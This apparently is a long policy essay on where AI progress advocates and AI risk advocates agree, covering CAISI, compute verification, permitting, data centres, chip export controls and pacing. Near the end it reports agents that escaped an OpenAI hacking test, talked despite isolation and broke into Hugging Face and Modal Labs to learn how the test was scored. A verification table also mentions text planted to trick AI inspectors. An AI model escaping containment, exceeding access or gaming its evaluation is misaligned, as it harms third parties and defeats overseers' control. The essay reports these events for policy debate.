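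The plan would also make Commerce the lead agency on frontier AI, with CAISI supplying tests and analysis to the agencies responsible for particular dangers, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for biological risks and the National Security Agency for cyberattacks. One practical reason to choose Commerce is that nearly two-fifths of the AI Action Plan's recommendations already involve the department, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*.

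### What happened to CAISI in 2026

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman also supported a higher figure but wanted to protect the bill's chances.

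CAISI has been losing influence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the agency hired a director in April and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. It still had no permanent head in November. It had also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth as much as its British counterpart. Officials have renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

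Meanwhile, the White House has been taking control of CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the agency more prominence and money.

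The Institute for Progress had asked for CAISI to have autonomy and a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. CAISI now has something like the direct line, but not the autonomy. Progress advocates want good information for building and risk advocates want it for caution, so both lose when the agency's tests stay secret. Publication and a fixed term for the director would therefore belong on a joint list alongside the budget.

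### Checking how other people use their chips

A company or country that promises to limit automated AI research gains an advantage if it cheats. Rivals will want to check, but the party under inspection won't want them to see its trade secrets or military data. Verification technology is meant to let rivals check compliance without seeing that information. Within the United States, the threat of legal action might be enough to prevent cheating, but it doesn't apply to a Chinese company.

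The Institute for Progress describes four methods, none of them mature.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Metering | Devices in a data centre record signals such as power draw, which looks different when operators train a model and when they run a finished one | Operators may be able to disguise training as ordinary use |
| Chip mechanisms | Secure hardware in the chip reports on the code it is running | Today's chips do this only to a limited extent |
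| Spot checks | A system reruns a small sample of the work and compares the results | It can sample only the work that operators declare |
| AI inspectors | A trusted AI system reads the secret records, reports whether the operator broke the agreement, and then wipes its memory | Operators may plant text that tricks the inspector |

A simplified example explains the appeal of spot checks. Suppose an inspector reruns a random 1% of jobs, and a cheater needs to run a certain number of forbidden ones. The chance of catching at least one is

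1 − 0.99^(number of forbidden jobs)

The chance of detection is about 10% if there are ten forbidden jobs, 63% if there are a hundred and 95% if there are 300. A small sample is therefore likely to catch large violations but miss small ones. It can't catch any in undeclared data centres, so the Institute for Progress also wants intelligence agencies to look for these sites using satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales.

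By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on verification. The Institute for Progress counts over 1,300 AI company employees who signed the July letter asking for verification tools. Companies have little reason to hire more people to build them because nobody buys them yet, and universities can't afford the equipment. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and a good test cluster tens of millions. Most of the promising ideas have never become working prototypes.

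The Institute for Progress proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry. Its members would decide what governments and companies need to be able to check, and by when. They would then give grants, lend hardware, run competitions and build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders can verify. In the most ambitious competition, each team would get a small cluster of real AI chips and sign mock agreements with the other teams, such as a promise to run finished models but not train new ones. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken one.

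The proposal acknowledges that American government involvement may make foreign governments trust the results less, but accepts this for the sake of speed. That is a serious drawback if the main purpose is an agreement with China. The best remedy may be to let foreign teams compete, which the proposal allows.

The two movements have different reasons to want verification. Progress advocates should want it because, without good tools, countries could check only crude limits, such as the closure of whole data centres. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who would like a halt to the most dangerous development, published their own survey of verification methods in 2024 because a halt also needs checking. The two sides can fund the same laboratory and still disagree about how to use its inventions. If AI progress slows, the technology will still have some uses, such as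 letting companies prove to each other that none of them trains models on dangerous virology data.

### Defensive acceleration

Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, asked in testimony to a House committee why the government should pay for AI research when companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. One answer is that a company bears only a small part of the harm if somebody misuses its product, so it spends too little on preventing that harm.

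In November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published an essay proposing a wider programme based on a similar idea, which he called "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. He shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thinks its direction matters, and that people should speed up the kinds that make defence easier than attack. His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of viruses, secure software, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true.

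Buterin proposes a version of differential technological development in which defences work without a powerful central authority, because he fears such an authority nearly as much as the attackers. The Institute for Progress is happy to use the state, and its list includes national stockpiles and more work for the intelligence agencies. An air filter would suit both, but a government registry of AI chips would probably suit only the Institute for Progress.

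In 2025 the Institute for Progress published *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of projects of this kind. Its opening essay, *Preparing for Launch* by Fist, Burga and Hwang, argues that slow approvals will hold up new drugs, that many scientific datasets aren't accessible for training AI, and that public research funding is broken. The essay accepts the criticism that AI safety proposals rely too much on "brittle, top-down control", such as licences for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. But it also treats the dangers as real, and estimates that safety research makes up around 2% of published AI papers and receives roughly $100 million a year.

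Cybersecurity is the most promising field for this approach. Under the Great Refactor project, AI systems would translate hundreds of millions of lines of important open-source code into Rust, a programming language that rules out many common types of security flaws. Another project, Operation Patchlight, would give software maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure free computing power and AI tools to find security holes before attackers do. Defenders have an advantage because AI companies can let them use new models first. The Institute for Progress argues that with better defences, the government would not have needed to restrict the deployment of Mythos.

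Defenders have no such head start against engineered viruses. An attacker mostly lacks knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories, stockpiles and clinical trials, which take years. The Institute for Progress acknowledges that the measured help AI gave novices was not significant as of mid-2025, but it wants to begin now because defences take so long to build. It recommends:

- a law requiring companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders;
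- $80 million a year for the CDC to look for unfamiliar viruses in wastewater, travellers and clinics;
- larger reserves of respirators and spare capacity for making vaccines and drugs;
- large trials of germ-killing ultraviolet light and other ways of cleaning indoor air.

Britain has gone further than the United States in directly funding alignment research. Its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from government, charities and companies, including Anthropic. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, and the fund had grown to about £27 million and given money to its first 60 projects. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British body that funds risky research, separately committed £59 million to a programme on mathematical safety guarantees for AI systems. These sums are small compared with what AI companies spend, but large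 for a field that had about $100 million a year by the Institute for Progress's count.

### Prizes, advance purchases and focused research organisations

Progress researchers care about how governments distribute research money as well as how much they provide. They object to funding nearly all research through grants to university professors, who then spend much of their time on paperwork. They often recommend three alternatives.

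A prize suits a problem with a clear goal and no obvious best approach, because the funder pays only for success and people outside the field can enter. ZPrize, a set of competitions funded by the cryptography industry, is one precedent. It distributed over $4 million to teams that sped up zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a computer did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Entrants improved performance by 2.3 to 11.3 times on average, depending on the category, and by up to 150 times in one category. They published all their code. Nobody knows how much of this would have happened without the prize, and the proofs are still far too slow for the largest AI models. But verification needs better proofs, so the $4 million seems well spent.

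Prizes work badly when competitors can't afford to take part, so the Institute for Progress would use simple cash prizes for problems that need only data and clever code, and would provide chips and research budgets for its mock-agreement competition.

In an advance purchase, a funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet or that companies have no reason to make in large quantities. The best evidence comes from a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to supply it to poor countries. Participating manufacturers had to sell doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return, the fund added $3.50 to the price of their early doses, which helped to pay for new factories. The money was enough to subsidize about 430 million doses, or three each for 143 million children.

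In 2020, the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder estimated that the scheme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives. Kremer had helped to develop the idea, so he isn't a neutral judge, and some of those children would have received the vaccine without the scheme. More importantly, companies had already developed pneumococcal vaccines for rich countries, so the scheme is good evidence that advance purchases can speed up manufacturing and delivery, but much weaker evidence that they can spur invention. The Institute for Progress wants the government to make advance purchases of antivirals that work against many kinds of virus, most of which have yet to be invented.

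A focused research organisation is a temporary non-profit team that builds one tool or dataset, typically over about five years. It suits work that is too large for a university laboratory and too unprofitable for a company, such as the Great Refactor or a prototype verifiable data centre. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has allocated $1.5 billion over ten years to X-Labs, an initiative for organisations of this general type. The White House's *A New Golden Age* urges agencies to fund "mission-driven research organizations" and to put individual scientists ahead of established institutions. There is little evidence that such teams do better than ordinary grants, because the first ones started only in 2021 and nobody has run a proper comparison.

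### Where AI risk advocates ask for the same things

AI risk advocates base their proposals on a deadline. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that safeguards should be ready by the time AI systems can do research and engineering largely by themselves, because dangers could become severe soon afterwards. It proposes four safeguards: developers should understand how their systems are trained and tested even when AI does the work, detect AI systems that misuse the company's computers, quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic capabilities, and prevent theft of their software.

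The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to write guidelines that would also include much of this, covering risk thresholds, human oversight and the monitoring of AI agents. If a system crossed a threshold, officials and companies would consider moving people and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work and ordinary products. But the institute describes the guidelines mainly as a planning exercise and doesn't ask anyone to commit to following them.

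| Proposal | Institute for Progress | AI risk advocates | Extent of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger testing agency | At least $84 million a year, with an advisory role | Similar or larger budget; many also want legal powers | Budget, but not powers |
| Reports of dangerous incidents and capabilities | Required by law | Required, and fast | Close |
| Verification technology | Consortium, prizes, pilot data centre | The same research, partly to police a halt | Research, but not use |
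| Protection against theft of AI models | Guidelines and a prototype secure facility | Security good enough to stop outsiders, staff and AI systems | Close |
| Alignment research | Contracts with companies and research grants | Much more money | Broad |
| Pandemic defence | Screening, detection, stockpiles, cleaner air | The same | Nearly complete |
| Cyber defence | AI tools for defenders, safer code | Support, with less emphasis | Broad |
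| General science funding and faster drug approval | A central cause | Few have a settled position | Mostly one-sided |
| Safeguards as a condition of automated research | Voluntary guidelines | Binding minimum | Little |

Pandemic defence, incident reports and the testing agency do best on the stability test. If AI progress stalls, officials will still need to test foreign AI models for hidden flaws. If it moves faster than expected, both sides will want more testing and reports. Support for alignment research is less secure, because progress advocates who decide that AI is an ordinary technology may see little reason for the government to fund it.

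The proposals both sides support would also cost little. The Institute for Progress's requests for CAISI and virus detection add up to $164 million a year. The 1% of GDP that Jones found worth spending in most cases would be roughly 1,800 times as much in the United States. Many of the other requests have no stated cost, and private spending also counts toward the 1%, but the gap is so large that agreeing on these proposals settles very little about how much safety is worth.

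### Objections

Some AI risk advocates worry that money for safety research will make AI more capable, as has happened before. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them concerned about AI risk, showed how to train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. The technique later helped turn language models into popular products, most notably ChatGPT. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared many models' scores on safety tests with a measure of their general ability and found that more capable models scored higher on many of the tests. A funder who rewards progress on those tests may be paying for capability.

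The best reply is to choose research that doesn't speed up AI. Work on virus detectors or tamper-proof power meters won't make language models more capable. It is harder to tell whether alignment research speeds up AI, and the AI companies' contributions to the British fund can reasonably be interpreted either way. Progress advocates mostly don't share the worry, because they see more useful AI systems as a benefit. An alignment programme that also speeds up AI might therefore keep their support but lose that of some of the people who first asked for it.

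Progress advocates fear instead that an agency with 184 experts will turn into a licensing body. CAISI has no power to approve or block models, but it would write the risk thresholds, and a later Congress or president could make them compulsory. Crawford objects to this kind of agency, and the Institute for Progress shares some of his concern. But the Mythos episode weakens the argument for keeping CAISI small, because the government restricted the model's deployment even though it had no licensing body and little expertise. Officials who don't understand a technology will probably restrict it more crudely. A law could also make licensing less likely by stating that CAISI's findings are advisory, although AI risk advocates who want binding rules would see that as a loss.

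The third objection, also from AI risk advocates, is that politicians may find it easier to spend money on defences than to limit AI companies, and may then consider the problem solved. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restrictions, and even the Institute for Progress writes that better resilience could raise the threshold at which pacing becomes necessary. That is reasonable for cyberattacks, since a well-defended country can cope with more capable hacking tools, but much less so for loss of control, because safer code and cleaner air would do little against an AI system able to find ways round them.

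Buterin doesn't treat defence as a substitute for limits on AI. In a January 2025 follow-up essay, he considered what to do if defences and legal liability weren't enough, and discussed a way to cut the world's available AI computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. AI risk advocates can likewise support defensive spending, as long as they don't agree to drop their other demands in return.

### What the United States has funded

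By early December 2026 Congress had funded very little of this list. Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and up to $10 million to CAISI for the 2026 budget year. In June the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. This pilot programme gives academics the computing power and data they need to study advanced AI. Making it permanent would help safety researchers outside the companies, but the committee's vote did not provide any money for it.

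The administration has taken up several of progress advocates' ideas about how to fund science, including X-Labs, while trying to fund much less of it. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the president's science adviser told Congress in July that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. According to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), the president asked for a cut of nearly 55% to the NSF, which pays for much of the country's basic research. The House bill would cut the agency's funding by about 20%, to $7 billion.

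For the new AI models themselves, the administration has relied on companies' promises. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, without saying how officials would monitor it. He then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026) and asked his science advisers for a report on the risks. CAISI's 2027 budget is still undecided. The temporary law that keeps federal science agencies running expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

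## Proposals on permits, power, chips and data centres

On 3 December 2026, while CAISI was still waiting for its budget, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a broad overhaul of the rules for approving energy and infrastructure projects. Progress advocates had argued for such changes for years, and AI risk advocates have no particular objection to power lines or apartments. But new power lines will also supply data centres, where companies train and run AI models. Some AI risk advocates want more data centres in the United States and others want none, so the agreement about permits does not extend to them.

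### Who approves a power line or a data centre

Most data centres are on private land, so their developers mainly need permission from state and local governments. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) describes the role of federal agencies, which mostly concerns the electricity supply.

| Project | Who mainly decides | Federal involvement |
|---|---|---|
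| Data centre on private land | Local zoning boards and state agencies | Air and water permits, which states often issue under federal law |
| Gas power plant | State agencies | Air permits, and federal approval for new interstate pipelines |
| Nuclear plant | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A federal licence |
| Interstate power line | Each state on the route | Permission to cross federal land or waters |

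The National Environmental Policy Act usually applies to projects that need a federal permit. The agency has to study the project's effects and let the public comment before it decides. Fewer than 1% of these reviews take the longest form, an environmental impact statement, but big pipelines and power lines often need one. TechInformed cites a White House council's finding that these statements took 4.5 years on average and that a quarter took more than six. Newsday mentions a study in which they ran to nearly 600 pages. Both figures describe the largest and most disputed projects, and reviews of ordinary projects are shorter.

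Opponents can then sue. Two-thirds of solar projects face a lawsuit, according to the clean-energy trade group BCSE, though that presumably means large projects that go through federal review. Agencies write longer studies to protect themselves, so the threat of a lawsuit also delays projects that nobody challenges.

New transmission lines take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build, partly because of lawsuits and partly because each state on the route can refuse. Suppose a $2 billion line would save customers in three states $3 billion, but the middle state would get only $300 million of the savings and pay $500 million of the cost. Its regulators would have good reason to refuse, and the other two states would lose a line worth building.

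Companies can usually build a data centre faster than anyone can build a power plant for it. The Electric Power Research Institute projects that data centres will use 9–17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% in 2024. Instead of waiting for the grid, some developers have put generators on their own sites, which lets them avoid some of the approvals that utilities need. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* reports that more than three-quarters of the on-site power now coming online at data centres runs on natural gas. Slow approval of power lines therefore hasn't stopped the data centre boom, which is a problem for anyone hoping that red tape will slow AI, and it has probably made the boom dirtier.

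### What the 2026 law changed

Republicans and Democrats nearly agreed on a permitting bill in 2024. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Building Energy Dominance* (2026), it collapsed because the election removed the Republicans' main reason to deal, which was to end a ban on new gas exports. Many conservatives also distrusted the power-line reforms that Democrats wanted. The House then passed a narrower bill, the SPEED Act, by 221 votes to 196, CIO Dive reports.

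The 2026 act passed the Senate 62–33, with 15 Democrats in favour. It tightens review deadlines and cuts the time to sue over an energy project from years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). It also limits states' power to challenge projects over water quality and to delay some interstate power lines.

*What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) explains that under the act, federal regulators must make large data centres pay for both their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. The office of Martin Heinrich, a Democratic senator who co-wrote the bill, says data centres could pay about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, compared with about $20 billion under the old policy. Heinrich has an obvious interest in a high estimate, but the requirement addresses the most common complaint about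 data centres, that they raise other people's electricity bills.

Clean-energy and fossil-fuel companies both supported the act, and environmental groups split. The Sierra Club opposed it, as did a coalition of 185 groups that called it a "back-door deal" for AI data centres, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill's Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026). Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democratic senator from Nevada, voted against it because she thought it undermined the rights of Native American tribes. A faster process favours whatever the government of the day wants to approve. Sheldon Whitehouse, another of the act's Democratic authors, wanted it to produce more renewable energy, which Trump has not been keen to support, according to Portuondo's *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (2026).

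The new US permitting law will do less for data centres than its critics or supporters suggest. Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026), in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*, point out that state and local governments still control most of the zoning and permits. Even before the law, a court ruling that narrowed the Clean Water Act had let dozens of data centres skip a slow federal water permit, Willson (2026) reports in *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping*.

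### What the Institute for Progress wants

The Institute for Progress made its recommendations on electricity and data centres in August, before the act passed. They go further than faster paperwork:

- **Quicker connections.** A new power plant often waits years while the grid operator upgrades enough lines to carry its full output at any time. The Institute would let it connect early if its owner agrees to cut output when the lines are crowded. Large customers could make a similar deal. A data centre that stopped drawing power from the grid during the 50 worst hours of the year would give up about 0.6% of its running time.
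- **Secure permits.** Once a project has its permits, a president should find it harder to disrupt. This would protect a wind farm from one administration and a pipeline from the next.
- **A way past a reluctant state.** After states have had a year to act, a developer could apply to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity and gas. The customers who benefit from the line would pay for it.
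- **A shared fund.** Data centre developers would pay for the power they need and insure other customers against the chance that a company gets a line built for a data centre and then abandons the project. The Institute estimates that the largest companies could put in $15–25 billion over five years.

The Institute proposes special industrial zones for data centres in places that volunteer, with the agreement of both the state and the local government. Developers would sign enforceable contracts with the community, covering terms such as guaranteed tax revenue, school funding or computing time for a local university, and would have to build or buy enough new power. In return, they would get faster federal permits. Congress would pay for independent experts to advise small towns in their negotiations with some of the world's richest companies.

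This is a good answer to residents who object to noise, water use and higher bills. It does little for people who object to what the computers will do, because the developer promises nothing about that.

### Where AI risk advocates disagree with each other

Few AI risk advocates object to permitting reform for homes and clean energy. They support such reforms for the same reasons as anyone else, and hardly ever because of AI. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the largest funders of AI safety work, also set up a $120 million fund for abundance causes, with half the money coming from Patrick Collison.

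Others want the United States to build more computing capacity as a safety measure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote the paper on growth and existential risk, argued in 2024 that the largest AI data centres belonged in America. He feared that a foreign government could steal models from data centres abroad or seize the machines. American officials can also inspect a data centre in Texas more easily than one in the Gulf. Anthropic, whose leaders warn about catastrophic risk, said in 2025 that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of electrical capacity by 2028, an expansion from which the company would profit.

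The Institute for Progress also argues that a large lead would give American companies room to slow down for safety and American negotiators something to offer China. The Institute estimated in August that the lead was about eight months and that good policy might stretch it to more than two years. It worries that China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States last year, after the two were level in 2010.

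The weakness of this argument is that a lead allows companies to be cautious but doesn't ensure that they will be. A company that is two years ahead of China may be only two weeks ahead of its American rivals, so it has just as much reason to hurry. The lead improves safety only if companies or the government use some of it for safety work, and the Institute's proposals contain no commitment to do so.

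Opponents of new data centres point out that computing power speeds up AI research. According to the Institute itself, the leading companies now use more of their computing power to develop new models than to serve customers. This suggests that new capacity is more likely to hasten dangerous systems than to help users such as hospitals. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares take this argument further and propose forbidding anyone to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. People who agree with them will see an expedited permit for a giant data centre as a danger in itself, but will have no objection to one for a railway.

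In principle, someone who wants pacing could accept the data centre if its owner used it for customers, safety work and defence instead of the riskiest research. But that compromise depends on verification tools that aren't ready.

### Bans and moratoriums

Most people who fight data centres are worried about electricity bills, water, noise and air pollution, not superintelligence. The Institute for Progress reports that, as of August, 14 states were considering moratoriums, New York had paused permits for the largest new data centres, and even Texas had stopped approving new grid connections until it finished an audit. Opponents blocked or delayed at least dozens of projects in the first quarter of 2026.

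The November elections strengthened the push to restrict data centres. Voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict them, including at least 17 complete bans, Liu and colleagues report. New Democratic governors in at least nine states had campaigned on pausing or restricting construction. In September the House had passed a milder bill that directs states to consider federal standards. Both of its lead sponsors were in competitive races, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026).

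Poll results depend on the question. A Politico poll cited by The New Republic found 37% of people in favour of data centres and 28% against. When Gallup asked about an AI data centre in people's own area, a supermajority was opposed. Many voters seem to object more to having a data centre nearby than to the industry itself, and the opt-in zones might satisfy some of them.

In December 2025, more than 230 environmental groups called for a national moratorium on new data centres. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, did the same that month, saying that democracy needed time to catch up with the technology. He has also warned that people could lose control of AI, making him one of the few politicians who combine local complaints about data centres with concern about catastrophic risk.

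The Institute mainly objects that a ban on data centres would slow useful AI along with risky research. The effect could be uneven. In a simplified example, a company has 100 units of computing power, uses 60 for research and 40 for customers, and plans to grow to 250 next year in the same proportions. With a ban, it would stay at 100.

| | Research | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Planned, without a ban | 150 | 100 |
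| Ban, same proportions | 60 | 40 |
| Ban, everything goes to research | 100 | 0 |

Research slows in both cases, by a third or more. But a company that fears its rivals would protect its research first and ration its customers' access, so the ban would fall hardest on the uses that almost everybody likes. A national ban would also send some construction abroad, and a county ban would often send it to the next county. Local bans may protect the people who live there, but they would do very little to slow AI.

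The case for a ban is stronger than the Institute acknowledges. Building sites are visible by satellite, whereas nobody can yet check from outside whether a company is running automated research. Someone who expects disaster within two years might reasonably prefer a crude limit that officials could enforce now to a precise one that needs five years of laboratory work.

### Export controls on chips

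Export controls raise a similar problem, because they limit computing power abroad in the hope of making AI safer at home. The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and some of the machines that make them.

The Institute for Progress calculates that the controls on machines have given the United States 50 to 100 times China's capacity to produce AI computing power. But American companies have only about ten times as much computing power to use as China does. If both estimates are right, for every 100 units that America and its allies produce, China makes one or two and has access to about nine, ignoring what other countries use and what was left over from earlier years. At least three-quarters of China's AI computing power would therefore come from American and allied chips. The Institute says China gets this computing power through government-approved sales,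 smuggling, foreign factories that make chips for Chinese front companies, and chips rented over the internet. The White House says that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

The Institute backs bills that would close these gaps:

- The MATCH Act would push allied governments to stop selling China any deep-ultraviolet immersion machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips.
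- The AI OVERWATCH Act would write the limits on the best chips into law.
- The Chip Security Act would require chips to report their location, which would make smuggling harder and might make officials more willing to sell to friendly countries.

Many AI risk advocates support controls on chips because fewer companies at the frontier means fewer that could cause a disaster and fewer that would have to agree to slow down. Progress advocates who support the controls usually care more about keeping America ahead.

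The chip industry and free traders oppose US controls on chip exports to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. He argues that they push Chinese customers towards local suppliers such as Huawei, which then grow faster. Trump partly accepted this argument when he allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Free traders add that lost sales leave American companies with less money for research, and that limits on trade are hard to remove once an industry depends on them.

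Huang has a lot of money at stake, but the evidence doesn't clearly refute him. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in Thailand, which suggests that the local ones aren't good enough yet. But ten times as much computing power has given American companies a lead of only about eight months, by the Institute for Progress's own estimate. Chinese companies make up some of the difference by training on the outputs of American models, which chip controls only partly prevent. The Institute cites an American industry estimate that stopping this could add about seven months to the lead.

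Whether the two movements would still agree on export controls depends on China. If the United States wanted a joint slowdown, relaxing controls would be one of the most valuable things it could offer China. AI risk advocates would probably make that trade, but progress advocates who want to beat China would not. If AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, the free traders would have the stronger case, and many progress advocates would join them.

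### The left's criticism of abundance

The New Republic article accuses the abundance movement of helping AI companies while talking about housing. Some of its evidence is about money and lobbying. For example, the head of a new abundance group had lobbied for OpenAI. This evidence shows who likes the movement's ideas, but not whether those ideas are wrong.

Its stronger argument is about the abundance advocates' ideas. They say that public meetings, air-quality rules and lawsuits stop the country from building. But those are the main tools that communities now use against data centres, and the boom suggests that companies with enough money can build anyway. In Memphis, the article reports, Elon Musk's company xAI ran a data centre on gas turbines without going through the permitting process, in an area that already had bad air. Some city council members didn't know about it because more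 than a dozen local officials had signed secrecy agreements.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, calls the abundance agenda a "very convenient tool" for AI companies that want to justify using more power. It argues that these companies take up scarce renewable electricity and that their demand gives politicians an excuse to approve more fossil fuels.

Abundance advocates have a reasonable reply to some of this. The country can build data centres because their owners are very rich and need few federal permits, advantages that a housing association or the developer of a four-state power line lacks. If data centres are using up the clean electricity, that is a reason to produce more of it. And Memphis was a failure to enforce the rules, which a more capable government would have prevented. Some in the movement also want to keep AI at a distance. Marshall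 Kosloff, who hosted its 2025 conference, says that when he was asked for the abundance position on AI, he answered, "We want nothing to do with that."

The reply is weaker on who gets a veto. An abundance advocate who thinks neighbours should not be able to block an apartment building has to either explain why they should be able to block a data centre or accept that they shouldn't. The best explanation is that new apartments lower rents nearby, whereas most of the benefit from a data centre goes elsewhere. That supports making developers pay the community, as the Institute proposes. It also means that permitting reform can't be neutral about what people build, so it is harder to separate from the argument about AI.

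### Which items pass the stability test

The table below applies the stability test to the main proposals. Neither movement has adopted an official list, so the table shows what each would probably want.

| Proposal | If AI progress stalls | If AI progress speeds up | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster approval of homes, clean power and ordinary power lines | Both still want it | Both still want it, though the lines may also serve data centres | Yes |
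| Data centres pay for their own power and grid upgrades | Protects customers from paying for abandoned projects | Protects them from soaring demand | Yes |
| Faster approval of data centres | Progress advocates lose interest | Many AI risk advocates want it stopped | No |
| Ban on new data centres | AI risk advocates lose interest | Progress advocates oppose it unless the danger is plain | No |
| Limits on selling chips and machines to China | Free traders gain support | Both want them, until a deal with China is possible | Partly |
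| Chips that report their location | Still helps to enforce whatever limits remain | More valuable, including for checking an agreement | Mostly |

The items that pass do so largely because they have little to do with AI risk. Agreeing to them would make electricity cheaper and cleaner and might help the two movements trust each other, but it wouldn't settle how much computing power anyone should have.

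The most promising bargain would attach conditions to faster approval of data centres. In return for a place in one of the Institute's zones, a developer could agree to install tamper-proof meters, protect its models from theft, and let CAISI test verification tools on the site. Progress advocates would get their data centres, and AI risk advocates would get machines that could be checked later. Because the two sides would be trading rather than pursuing a shared goal, either might abandon the deal if AI developed in ways it didn't expect. But the equipment would be much cheaper to install during construction than afterwards, and it would still work if the politics changed.

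## Proposals on how fast AI should advance

The two movements disagree most about how quickly companies should build more capable AI. A company can install tamper-proof meters in its data centre without promising anything about that pace. Many progress advocates will fund virus detectors and better tests but refuse to slow AI research, and AI risk advocates disagree among themselves about how much to slow it. Two events in July 2026 moved this argument from blogs to company boardrooms.

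### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents that escaped its hacking test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

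Nobody got hurt and the damage was small, but it was alarming that hundreds of agents had cooperated on something no human had asked for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned that within 6 to 12 months a more skilled swarm with the same flaws might take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That is a guess by a competitor of OpenAI, but Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have reported similar, milder incidents of their own.

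The break-in changed some people's minds about timing. Axios reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Mowshowitz had opposed forcing companies to slow down because he thought it was too early and the available tools were poor. After the break-in, he thought OpenAI in particular might have to stop and fix its models. According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

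### Who signed the July letter

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,224 signatures within about a day and more than 1,300 by August. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

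Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed the letter. Senior people, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed at a much higher rate. Hardly anyone from Elon Musk's AI company signed.

The signatories agreed on less than their number suggests. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy and has many accelerationist followers signed while promising to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Both can want a way to slow AI development while having very different plans for using it. Soares thought the letter was far too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse,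 the authorities would close it at once.

### The evidence for its three claims

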